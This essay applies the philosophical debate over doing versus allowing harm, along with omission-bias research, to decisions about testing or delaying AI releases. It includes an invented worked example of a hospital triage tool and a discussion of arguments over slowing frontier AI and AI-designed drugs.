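In 1975 the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him to drown. Rachels thought Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. If most killings seem worse, other features of those cases must explain it.

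The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* collects the replies. Frances Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal, because she thinks that if the only way to bring the boy back to life were to kill one of them, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn argued that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how much blame an unjustified act deserves. For example, the police need less reason than a neighbour to enter your home, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so comparing them can't show which act would have been easier to justify.

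Quinn's reply matters most for AI releases, where nobody wants anyone to die and the dispute is entirely about justification. In another of Kamm's cases, which is closer to that situation, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom because poisonous snakes will reach the town within hours. Someone is blocking the road, and the driver will arrive too late unless he runs that person over. Kamm thinks he must not do it, even to save five. A developer is in a similar position if it releases early to help waiting patients and other patients die as a result, except that it takes a risk of killing and doesn't know who the victims would be.

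### Where the line falls

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, asks how we can tell whether the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters before we know what it is. On Philippa Foot's account, people do harm if they start the chain of events that leads to it, or keep that chain going when it would have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle that would have stopped the chain, or fail to put one in the way. Foot connected this distinction with negative rights, which protect us from interference, and positive rights, which entitle us to help. She held that negative rights are generally stronger.

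Quinn tried to explain why negative rights should be stronger. He argued that if other people were allowed to injure or kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community, and your own wishes about it would have no authority. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't pick out anything special about negative rights, since we could divide rights arbitrarily, such as into those over the upper and lower halves of the body, and give one set priority.

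Fiona Woollard has tried to fill this gap by arguing that our bodies and belongings are truly ours only if we have two protections. A constraint against doing harm protects them from intrusion by other people, and a permission to allow harm protects us from being morally required to put them constantly at other people's service. The permission means a developer may hold back its own product, at least within limits.

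Jonathan Bennett thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm had no moral importance. On his account, you do harm if most of the other ways you could have behaved would have avoided it, and you allow harm if most of them would have led to it anyway. Pouring salt on a slug counts as killing it, because almost anything else you might have done would have left it alive. If you fail to move a slug out of the path of a car, you let it die, because it would also have died if you had done almost anything else. The number of alternatives that would have avoided the harm seems morally trivial. Bennett suggested that killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid.

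Quinn doubted that Bennett had correctly distinguished doing harm from allowing it. Suppose that if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electrical circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement by Henry would prevent this. By Bennett's test, Henry does harm by keeping still, but most people would say that he lets Bill die.

Shelly Kagan argued against a different definition, on which you merely allow a harm if it would have happened without you. He imagined a king whose penniless younger brother starves because the king refuses to feed him. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so the definition implies that the king doesn't merely let him die, although he clearly does. If we ask instead what would have happened if the king had reacted differently, we lose the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because a bystander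 who watches someone drown could also have prevented the death by reacting differently.

Bennett and Kagan make a strong case that nobody has a simple way to define the difference between doing and allowing harm that fits every example. There may still be a difference, since it seems wrong for the driver in Kamm's case to run the person over. But the lack of a definition should make us careful with unfamiliar cases, including some AI releases.

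### The regulator, the developer and the doctor

A regulator that forbids the triage tool stops a willing company from supplying willing hospitals. The philosopher Jeff McMahan discusses similar cases. In one, someone jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has set up, and an enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to kill the jumper. In another, a man learns that his accountant is about to give a tenth of the man's income to save people in a poor village, and he phones to stop the payment. He seems only to let the villagers die. McMahan says the difference depends on who provided the help, whether it needs anything more from that person, and whether it is already working.

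Matthew Hanser classes such cases separately, as preventing people from being saved. He considers this no worse than letting them die, unless the means of rescue belong to somebody else. The help a regulator blocks does belong to somebody else, so on Hanser's account the regulator needs a better justification than a bystander needs for doing nothing.

A developer that holds back its own tool is more like the man who phones his accountant. The tool belongs to the developer and nobody relies on it yet, so the developer merely allows the deaths that follow. This changes once hospitals use the tool. Hanna imagines someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Hanna thinks the poisoner must give the warning, even if the poisoner could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Unlike the poisoner, a developer doesn't mean to kill, but it too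 has a special duty to stop harm that it set in motion. If it learns of a fault and says nothing, it cannot claim that it merely allowed the deaths that follow.

A doctor who declines to use the tool has a duty of care to her patient. If the tool would clearly help him, she can't excuse herself by saying that she only allowed the harm, just as parents who fail to feed their children can't. But she only needs to ask whether the tool is better for this patient on the evidence she has. If the evidence is weak, she may reasonably decline, and she doesn't have to put him at risk so that future patients get a better tool.

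It is less clear whether a faulty release does harm or allows it. A drug that poisons the liver starts a new chain of events, so it does harm on almost any account. But suppose a triage tool ranks a heart patient too low, and he dies of his heart disease when a doctor would otherwise have seen him sooner. By Foot's definition, this would count as allowing harm, because the tool removed an obstacle to his death. Quinn might disagree, because he thought an object serving your purposes can act on your behalf, like a train you choose not to stop because it is taking you where you want to go. Woollard has argued that the answer for people who design machines depends partly on conventions that society has yet to establish.

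On Hanser's account, the faulty tool and the overcautious regulator do the same kind of thing, because both keep patients from help that someone else would have given. A company that accuses regulators of killing patients in this way should accept the same charge against its own tool when that tool sends a heart patient to the back of the queue.

### Flanigan's charge against regulators

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan accuses regulators of killing. In *Responsibility and Regulation* (2018), she describes Adam Askew, a 17-year-old who died of liver disease in 2008. His doctor believed that an unapproved drug, defibrotide, could cure him, but the rules kept him out of the trial because his symptoms were not severe enough. A study released the next year found that the drug cured 36% of younger patients with less severe symptoms.

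Flanigan makes the argument with an invented case. Six dying patients invite Mark to bring them a drug that he expects to kill one of them and cure another. It would in fact kill Patty and cure Peter. Gloria delays Mark, and all six die of their disease. Flanigan says Gloria kills Peter. If Gloria had instead confirmed how little anyone knew about the drug and let Mark through, the drug would have killed Patty. But Mark would not have wronged her, because she had accepted the risk.

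This verdict rests on Flanigan's view that a physical description alone cannot distinguish killing from letting die. Cases of killing, she thinks, are roughly those in which someone is responsible for violating a negative right. In her view, patients have a right to buy medicine from a willing seller, and officials knowingly violate it when they enforce a ban that will lead to deaths. She compares these officials to a government that seizes and rations food, so that its citizens starve. Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017) summarizes the argument by saying that people can consent to taking a dangerous drug, but not to a policy that makes them wait.

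In *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, a review of Flanigan's book, Anomaly replies that by this standard building codes and traffic laws kill people too. Any set of rules saves some people and leads to the deaths of others who would have lived under different rules. If the rules benefit most people most of the time, everyone has a reason to accept them in advance. This is a good defence of having an approval system at all, since few of us know which drugs we will one day need. It is a less convincing answer to Askew, who already knew that the rule worked against him.

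Flanigan's definition is a bigger problem. If killing means violating a right, we have to know whether patients have that right before we can say whether regulators kill them. Calling the ban killing then adds nothing to the case against it, because if patients have the right, the ban wrongs them whatever we call it. Hanser's category avoids this difficulty and supports a more modest version of Flanigan's complaint, because a regulator that blocks other people's help needs a stronger justification than one that merely declines to fund it.

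Her defence of manufacturers also relies on consent. Patty asked for the drug, but patients who arrive at an emergency department don't usually choose the software that sorts them, and a heart patient whom the triage tool ranks too low may not know that the tool exists.

The argument does not apply to a developer's own decision to wait. Flanigan grants that manufacturers have "the right to decline to sell their products at all", and allows that moral caution may give them reason to set conditions on a sale. Her charge against regulators therefore does not imply that a company has a duty to release. A company would be closer to Gloria's position if it used a patent to stop a rival from supplying the same tool while it tested its own.

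### What the vaccination experiments found

Some psychologists suspect that the distinction between doing and allowing often reflects a mistake they call omission bias, the tendency to judge a harm caused by acting as worse than an equal harm caused by not acting. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children and a vaccine that prevents it but can have fatal side effects. The subjects marked the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own one-year-old.

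A parent who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10. In an experiment with 20 subjects, the highest rate they would accept averaged about 5.5, and 5.75 when the question was whether to support a law requiring vaccination.

Ritov and Baron then varied the story. In one version, all the deaths from side effects would occur among 100 susceptible children in every 10,000, and nobody could identify those children. This left the overall risk unchanged, but the average limit for one's own child fell to 4.35. In another version, the vaccine had no fatal side effects but failed to protect some children, and the limit rose to 7.1.

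The result for the imperfect vaccine is a reason for caution about the other results. A vaccine harms nobody by failing, so people who worried only about causing a death should still have accepted 9. Something else must have lowered the answers. The researchers have also described their subjects differently. The 1990 paper reports that most of them showed no bias, while Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, write that most subjects in one of the experiments answered well below 9 and that some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

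Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, argued that earlier studies had measured preferences in a way that made people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. They questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the risks on each side were balanced. The regret that people expected to feel after a bad outcome explained their choices better than any general dislike of acting. This expected regret led some of them to vaccinate and others to refuse.

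People also choose differently when they decide for others. In *A matter of perspective*, Zikmund-Fisher, Sarr and colleagues (2006) asked 2,399 people whether they would choose a vaccine that lowered the overall risk from a deadly flu. Of those who imagined being the patient, 48% chose the vaccine. The share rose to 57% among those who imagined being a parent, 63% for a medical director and 73% for a physician. Developers and regulators also decide for others, but they could be sued over a bad decision, a risk the survey participants did not face.

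The evidence is stronger for moral judgments than for decisions. In an earlier experiment described by Baron and Ritov, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill and knows which salad dressing will make him sick. Ten of 33 subjects thought it worse for the player to recommend the dressing than to keep quiet while his opponent chose it himself, and nobody thought the reverse. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated an experiment from the same research with 313 people. FORRT's record of replications, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists the attempt as successful. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* pooled 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that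 journals had favoured positive results.

### Why a bias does not settle the moral question

These experiments show that some people would accept more deaths to avoid causing any themselves. Calling this a bias means assuming that deaths we cause and deaths we allow matter equally, which Quinn and Woollard deny. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children by default, uses the word "bias" but grants that such preferences are "not necessarily irrational".

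Ritov and Baron also have an argument that doesn't depend on their data. Suppose you must either kill 5 people or let 10 die, and the victims will be picked at random from the same population either way. Everyone in that population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act. Defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die can accept this, because nobody has a complaint against an act that lowers their own risk.

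The argument fails when the risks fall on different people. If the triage tool's fault affects only heart patients, releasing the tool may raise their risk while lowering everyone else's, and they have no reason to agree to the release. The subjects who became warier when they heard about a susceptible group were perhaps following a sensible rule, but it couldn't help them because nobody could identify the group. A developer can often identify such a group by testing its tool separately on different kinds of patient.

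Psychological evidence weakens any defence of the distinction that rests on intuition alone. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease threatens 600 people. 72% of participants preferred a plan described as saving 200 of them for certain to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% preferred the same plan when it was described as leaving 400 to die. Kamm answers that the distinction survives in cases where everybody stands to lose, such as the drive for anti-venom. She is probably right about clear cases, but in borderline ones people's judgments may depend largely on the wording.

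### Whether governments can rely on the distinction

Some legal scholars accept that the distinction may matter for individuals but deny that a state can appeal to it. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule argue that if executions deter enough murders, the state may have a duty to carry them out. They reject the objection that the state commits an execution but only fails to prevent a murder. They argue that government is "a special kind of moral agent" because it sets the rules for everyone else, so what it permits is as much its policy as what it forbids. By the same reasoning, a drug regulator would have to treat deaths from delay and deaths from approval alike.

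Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, agrees that governments have special duties, but denies that this makes the murders they fail to deter equivalent to executions, which are purposeful killings. This distinction gives drug regulators little reason to count harm from releasing a drug for more than harm from delaying it, since they don't intend anyone's death either way.

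*Killing in Good Conscience* objects that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would justify any state injustice that was expected to prevent more harm than it caused. A regulator that counted all deaths equally would have to approve a triage tool that predictably sacrificed one group of patients to save a slightly larger group.

*Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* extends the challenge to criminal trials. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt because they consider it far worse to convict an innocent person than to let a guilty one go, even though some of the guilty will hurt people. This rule would be hard to defend if governments had to weigh both mistakes equally. Most people want to keep it, which suggests that a state may sometimes give one mistake more weight. Sunstein and Vermeule still give a regulator good reason to add less weight to harm from releasing than a private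 developer would, since the regulator is blocking help that others would provide.

### How much the weight changes

Let k be the number of deaths from waiting that count as much as one death from releasing. If k is 1, the two kinds of death count equally. On average, Ritov and Baron's subjects would accept about 5.5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from the flu, which implies a k of about 1.8. This estimate comes from 20 people's answers to a questionnaire and doesn't establish what k should be.

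On the triage tool's invented figures, an immediate release causes 200 deaths on average (10% of 2,000), and each week of waiting leads to 9 (90% of 10). For simplicity, suppose the test is certain to find any fault and every hospital would use the tool fully from the first day. Waiting is then better if 9 times the number of weeks is less than 200 times k. The table also gives the result if a fault is only 1% likely.

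| Value of k | Longest justified wait if a fault is 10% likely | Longest justified wait if a fault is 1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2 | 44 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 | 111 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 10 | 222 weeks | 20 weeks |

If the chance of a fault is 10%, the proposed eight-week test is justified at every value in the table, so Bennett and Quinn could agree to run it even if they disagreed about the ethics. To prefer immediate release, someone would have to count a death from releasing as little more than a third of a death from waiting. If the chance is 1%, the test is justified only when k is above about 4, so someone who sets k at 2 should release now and someone who sets it at 5 should test.

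According to *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm. If they are right, it can be fair to give extra weight to the deaths a release causes but not to the lives it saves, even though saving lives is also something the developer does. Quinn's reasoning also supports this asymmetry, because a person's authority over his own body gives him a claim against injury that a stranger's benefit doesn't cancel.

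A single value of k is a simplification. Kagan and Kamm both argue that a moral factor can matter more in one setting than in another. k should probably be close to 1 when the patients at risk have agreed to the release, or when the risk falls evenly on people who all stand to gain. It should be higher when a release endangers one group for the benefit of another. A developer that is unsure can try several values, and has to defend its choice only if they lead to different decisions.

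Even with a large k, deaths from waiting still count in full, because the weight multiplies only the deaths from releasing. With k at 10 and a 1% chance of a fault, a 30-week test would still be a mistake, because it would lose about 297 lives to avoid a harm weighted at 200. Only an infinite k would make the deaths from waiting irrelevant, and it would forbid every release, since no real test can rule out every fatal fault. Mogensen and MacAskill make a similar objection to the doctrine itself. Almost anything we do may harm someone in the distant future, so a strong enough ban on doing harm would leave us paralysed. Quinn's version avoids the most extreme form of this problem, because it requires a stronger justification for doing harm rather than forbidding it absolutely.

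## Counting what a delay costs

The triage example has so far assumed that every hospital would use the tool from the first day, and that a sound tool would then save 10 lives a week. To work out how many deaths the tool could have prevented during testing, the company has to estimate how many hospitals would actually use it and how well they manage without it. These estimates can change the total by a factor of ten.

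### The steps

1. Name the system and what people would use it for.
2. Estimate how much good it would do each week if everyone who could benefit had it.
3. Estimate what share of them would really use it, and how fast that share would grow.
4. Subtract the good that people get from whatever they use in the meantime, which may include a rival's version of the same thing.
5. Decide whether waiting postpones the benefit or destroys it.
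6. Convert the result into lives or into QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, where one QALY is a year of life in full health).
7. Give a range, and say what each end of it assumes.

The first step is to identify which systems would be delayed, and public arguments often skip it. In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives*, Newton (2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this "the baseline a slowdown would protect." Newton runs a company that assembles medical records, and was answering AI executives who had asked for slower development, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The plan in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) applies to the companies building the most capable general-purpose models. It would not switch off the 1,500 or more AI devices that the FDA has authorised, most of which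 do narrow jobs such as spotting strokes on scans. Newton partly concedes this, asking people who mean only frontier models to say so and to write an exemption for medicine. With that exemption, the only diagnostic errors that count against a slowdown are those a delayed frontier model would have prevented.

### Why the final level of use matters

The critics of slow drug approval were right that a gradual start does not reduce the loss from a delay, and some simple algebra shows why. Suppose hospitals take up the triage tool gradually, and a better tool replaces it T weeks from now. Let b be the number of lives it saves per week at full use, and u(t) the share of hospitals using it t weeks after release. If the company releases it today, it saves

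b × [u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T)].

If the company waits D weeks and hospitals then take the tool up at the same pace, it is in use for only T − D weeks and saves

b × [u(1) + u(2) + … + u(T − D)].

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the early weeks and leaves the last D weeks of use. If use has levelled off by then, the loss is b × D × u, where b is the weekly benefit, D is the length of the delay in weeks, and u is the share using the tool at the end. If use is still growing when the replacement arrives, u is the average share over those last D weeks.

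For the triage tool, an eight-week delay therefore means 80 more deaths if every hospital ends up using it (10 × 8 × 1) and 12 more if 15% do (10 × 8 × 0.15). Both figures assume that the tool is sound.

A company can easily overestimate or underestimate the harm from a delay. Suppose use climbs steadily to 15% over 30 weeks and the replacement arrives a year from now. The tool saves about 56 people if the company releases it now and about 44 if it waits eight weeks, so 12 more people die because of the delay. A company that counted only the people the tool would have saved in its first eight weeks on sale would put the loss at fewer than two.

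Low use also reduces the harm from a mistaken release. The estimate of 2,000 deaths from a hidden fault was for a tool in use at every hospital. At 15% use, the same fault would kill about 300 people before anyone noticed, or somewhat more if it took longer to notice with fewer hospitals using the tool. Applying the 15% to the benefits but not to the harms makes testing look more worthwhile than it is.

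The formula changes if the delay also holds up the tool's successors. This could happen if the engineers who run the tests also build the next version, or if the next version needs data from hospitals using this one. Every later version then arrives eight weeks late, and the loss is eight weeks of benefit from the version in use when the developer catches up. If that version is better and more widely used, and saves 10 lives a week in practice, the delay leads to 80 deaths instead of 12, most of them years after the test. This case probably fits frontier models better, since companies increasingly use each model to help build the next.

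### How many hospitals would use it

The 15% in the example echoes a claim circulating in 2026 that hospitals routinely use fewer than 15% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared. *The Deployment Has Already Happened. The Outcomes Haven't* (2026), an ICCN newsletter article for intensive-care staff, attributes the claim to the *State of Clinical AI Report 2026* from ARISE, a research network at Stanford and Harvard. ICCN's source for the number, though, is a February *Harvard Science Review* article about the report, and ICCN advises readers to treat the figure as "directional rather than precise."

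A company could not use even an exact figure to estimate u for its own product, because the figure is a share of devices and u is a share of hospitals or patients. Fifteen percent of 1,200 devices is 180, and those 180 could include a few that nearly every large hospital uses.

Figures for departments are closer to what the formula needs. According to the *AMA DiMe Phase 1 Landscape Report*, by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society, about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use, and only 15 to 25% of clinical departments get beyond evaluation to routine use. Some products spread much faster. ICCN reports that two-thirds of hospitals with Epic, a widely used records system, have "ambient" AI tools, which include software that drafts notes for doctors. A triage tool determines who waits, so hospitals will probably be slower to trust it than note-taking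 software. Newton describes nurses marching against monitoring software that flooded them with faulty alerts, and says hospitals were right to scale back such tools.

### What patients have in the meantime

The weekly benefit, b, is often harder to estimate than uptake, because nobody has measured it for most systems. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI. Nearly half of the studies tested models on exam-style questions, and only 5% used real patient data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that leading models now outscore most physicians on structured clinical evaluations, but that such results have not consistently changed patient outcomes.

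Newton offers two of the better studies. In the first, an AI warning system for sepsis monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Deaths from sepsis were 18.7% lower among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer. This is good evidence that responding quickly to an alert helps. But both groups had the tool, so the study doesn't show how many patients would have died in a hospital without it, which we would need to know to estimate the harm from a delay.

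The second study makes the right comparison. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or in the standard way, by two radiologists. Reading with AI support detected 29% more cancers without increasing false alarms, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. But doctors would have caught some of the extra cancers in time at the next screening, so a developer who entered the 29% into the formula as a fall in deaths would overstate the loss from waiting.

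Gains to individual patients may also not add up to an overall gain. Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, warned in a comment on a study of diagnostic delays during a trial of a cancer blood test that if AI sends more people for scans, they may all end up "queuing for longer." Triage has the same problem, because moving one patient up the queue moves another down. The company should measure deaths across a whole emergency department, not only among the patients its tool puts first.

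Two drugs developed with the help of AI show how much the harm from a delay depends on what patients can take instead. Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a skin disease. In a phase 3 trial (the large, late stage of testing), it did better than an existing pill, Sotyktu (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*). If zasocitinib comes late, patients can take Sotyktu or another treatment, and they lose only the extra benefit of the new drug. Rentosertib is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which stiffens the lungs. Even on existing drugs, patients typically live only two to four years after diagnosis, according to the trade publication PharmaVoice. If rentosertib works but arrives three years late, many of the people who would have benefited from it this year will not be alive to take it.

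### Benefits postponed and benefits lost

Those patients lose the benefit entirely, while the population as a whole only gets it later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that was curable a few years later. The formula already includes deaths like this, but it omits the possibility that the system never arrives.

Even a small chance of that can greatly increase the expected loss. Suppose the triage company is short of money, and an eight-week wait has a 10% chance of bankrupting it. If 15% of hospitals would otherwise have used the tool for two years, bankruptcy would lead to 156 deaths that the tool could have prevented. The expected loss from waiting is then about 26 lives (90% of 12 plus 10% of 156), more than double the original estimate. A company that makes this argument should be able to support it with its accounts.

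People make the same argument about AI in general. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment and that investors are easily frightened, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Nick Bostrom has made a related case in terms of life expectancy, which a later section examines. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of an AI winter baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again, and adds that people are unlikely to forget about a technology as useful as AI is supposed to be.

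Grace seems right that a permanent stop is unlikely. Even on wolajacy's account, steady improvements in computer chips would keep advancing AI after investors had left. But a slump could last many years, and for anyone who expects large benefits from AI, that possibility counts against a long, industry-wide pause. This risk has little bearing on whether a single developer should spend two months testing a product.

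### Why the daily death toll misleads

About 170,000 people die in the world every day, or 5.1 million in thirty days. An estimate of the lives lost by holding back a powerful AI system for a month should count only the deaths the system would have prevented.

Suppose a new general-purpose model has a 20% chance of leading to treatments that would prevent a tenth of all deaths, and that holding the model back for 30 days would delay those treatments by 15 days. The expected loss is 5.1 million × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 51,000 deaths, which is 1% of the headline figure but still very large. These inputs are invented, but anyone who quotes the 5.1 million is also implicitly assuming that the system is certain to work, that it would prevent every death, and that each day it is held back delays the cures by a full day.

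People make the same mistake with single diseases. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, and some people treat all of those deaths as a consequence of slowing AI down. In Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky, who lost her father to cancer more than ten years ago, says she reviewed the medical literature to see how far treatment had come since then. This is a sensible start, because the rate of progress without more powerful AI is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under the other decision.

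### Forecasts of cures

The boldest forecast is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where Amodei predicted that "powerful AI", roughly a country of geniuses in a data centre, would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

Amodei starts from the claim that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are new ways to measure or change living things. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at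 least ten times as often. He doubts that it could reach a hundred times, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

He also thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. A drug that works very well would get through trials in about a year.

It is too early to tell from AI-designed drugs whether he was right. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed as of October 2026. In July the same company, a software vendor, reported an analysis from a cancer conference that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials, of which 60 had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2 (IntuitionLabs, 2026). Many of the rest entered trials recently, so they have not necessarily failed.

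Two drugs are further along. Insilico Medicine began a phase 3 trial of rentosertib in the summer of 2026, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico used its AI platform to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* reports that the second drug, zasocitinib, met its goals in two phase 3 trials. The FDA should decide whether to approve it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). If approved, it could be considered the first approved AI drug, depending on how much of the work AI must do for a drug to count as one, since the FDA has no such category.

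Both drugs are waiting for trials or review, and neither needs a more powerful model than today's, so holding back the next frontier model would not delay them.

For future drugs, however, slow trials don't in themselves make a delay to AI less harmful, although people often cite them as if they did. If a trial takes eight years whatever happens, a drug that AI discovers a month late still reaches patients a month late. Slow trials absorb a delay only when drugs are already queuing for a limited number of trial places, because a drug that joins the queue late may then start its trial on the same day as it would have anyway. A critic who claims that a delay to AI does no harm would therefore have to show that good candidate drugs are piling up faster than anyone can test them.

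### Pierson's essay and the replies to it

Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Amodei once mentored, has more at stake in this argument than most people who write about it. She carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of cancer. Among women with that mutation, the risk of breast cancer rises to one in four by age 40. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026.

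Pierson is certain that AI will help cancer research but doubts that it will cure cancer soon. AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can practise without limit and check the results. Data about cancer come from experiments and trials whose pace is limited by how fast biological processes happen, and researchers cannot experiment freely on patients. She adds that researchers have yet to take full advantage of existing AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

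Her other example is a release that went badly. Anthropic feared that people would use its model Fable 5 to develop biological weapons, so at first it stopped the model from answering most basic questions about biology. Pierson notes that this made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker models. An estimate of benefits should therefore describe the product that people will actually get, including its restrictions.

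According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would personally wait longer for medical advances if this gave society time to deal with risks such as surveillance, warfare and inequality. Newton complains that the cost of caution "would not fall on the people asking for it." That is often true, but not of Pierson. Still, she can accept the risk of waiting only for herself. Others with her mutation may prefer to accept the risks of faster AI, and her willingness to wait does not reduce what they lose from a delay.

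Another answer is that a complete cure is the wrong test. Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?* calls it "quite the metric" for deciding whether AI is worth the disruption. The cost of developing a new medicine has roughly doubled every nine years, and if AI only reversed that trend, patients would gain a great deal without any single breakthrough. Planned Obsolescence's *The costs of caution* goes further, arguing that anyone who expects a cure for cancer by 2200 should think advanced AI has a good chance of bringing it much sooner. One reader replied that we can have such cures without building AI of that kind. Ralston (2026) makes the same case in *Stop!*, proposing specialised systems and wider use of existing AI instead.

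Raising the triage tool's use from 15% of hospitals to 30% for one year would save 78 lives, while an eight-week delay would lose 12. But this is a reason to delay the next system only if the delay helps existing tools spread, perhaps because the same people have to do both jobs. Otherwise, patients would be better off with both. Low use of existing tools also suggests that hospitals would be slow to adopt new ones, which lowers the estimated loss from a delay.

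### Choices that arithmetic cannot settle

People who agree on every fact about a delay can still reach different totals, partly because some deaths take away more years of life than others. If the 12 people who die waiting for the triage tool would each have had 4 more years in good health, as Mulligan assumed for Covid patients, 48 QALYs are lost. At 19 years each, his figure for the general population, the loss is 228.

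QALYs also let small benefits to many people outweigh large benefits to a few. If a better psoriasis pill gave 500,000 patients 0.02 QALYs each per year, a year's delay would lose 10,000 QALYs, the same as 500 deaths that each take away 20 years. Many people would rather prevent the deaths, and one way to justify this is to give extra weight to the worst off. Anyone who does so when counting the losses from delay has to do the same when counting the harms of release, since a faulty tool may also hurt the sickest patients most.

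Economists usually discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. At 3% a year, a life saved in ten years counts as 0.74 of a life saved today, and a life saved in fifty years as 0.23. Discounting barely changes the estimated cost of delaying the triage tool, but it greatly changes the estimate for cures that are decades away. Many philosophers reject discounting lives, because a person who dies in 2076 loses as much as one who dies now. A better reason to give distant benefits less weight is that they may never come, or that somebody else may have found the cure by then. But if an estimate already includes those chances, discounting for them counts them twice.

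Speculative benefits need the same treatment as speculative harms. Newton says that a thought experiment about runaway AI "should not outrank a randomized trial." That principle is attractive, but it would also exclude most forecasts of cures, which Amodei himself calls guesses. Leaving out everything uncertain would be a mistake, because even a small chance of curing a major disease is worth a lot. The estimate can include such benefits, multiplied by their probability and listed separately from measured benefits.

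An estimate that counts both profits and benefits to patients can easily count the same value twice. When a hospital buys the triage tool, money moves from one organisation to another, and patients benefit equally whatever the price. Lost sales matter morally if they change what happens to people, for example because the company would have spent the money on a better tool. The estimate should then include the lives that tool would save, rather than the revenue. Saved labour is more clearly a benefit. The Swedish radiologists whose reading workload fell by 44% could spend the time on other patients, if their hospitals let them.

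### Stating a range

The table compares the main assumptions about the triage tool. The last column gives the average number of deaths that the eight-week test would prevent if it were certain to find the fault.

| Assumption | Deaths from waiting, if the tool is sound | Deaths the test prevents on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital uses the tool | 80 | 200 |
| 15% of hospitals use it | 12 | 30 |
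| 15% use it, and their existing software already saves 4 of the 10 lives | 7 | 30 |
| 15% use it, and waiting has a 10% chance of ending the project | 26 | 30 |
| 15% use it, and successors that save 10 lives a week also come late | 80 | 30 |

Deaths from waiting range from 7 to 80, but a higher number does not always weaken the case for testing. Uptake changes the deaths from waiting and the harm from the fault in the same proportion, so the first two rows favour the test equally strongly. The result reverses only when testing also delays successors, because that adds to the deaths from waiting without changing the harm from the fault. A company that wants to skip the test should therefore explain why eight weeks of testing would hold up its next version.

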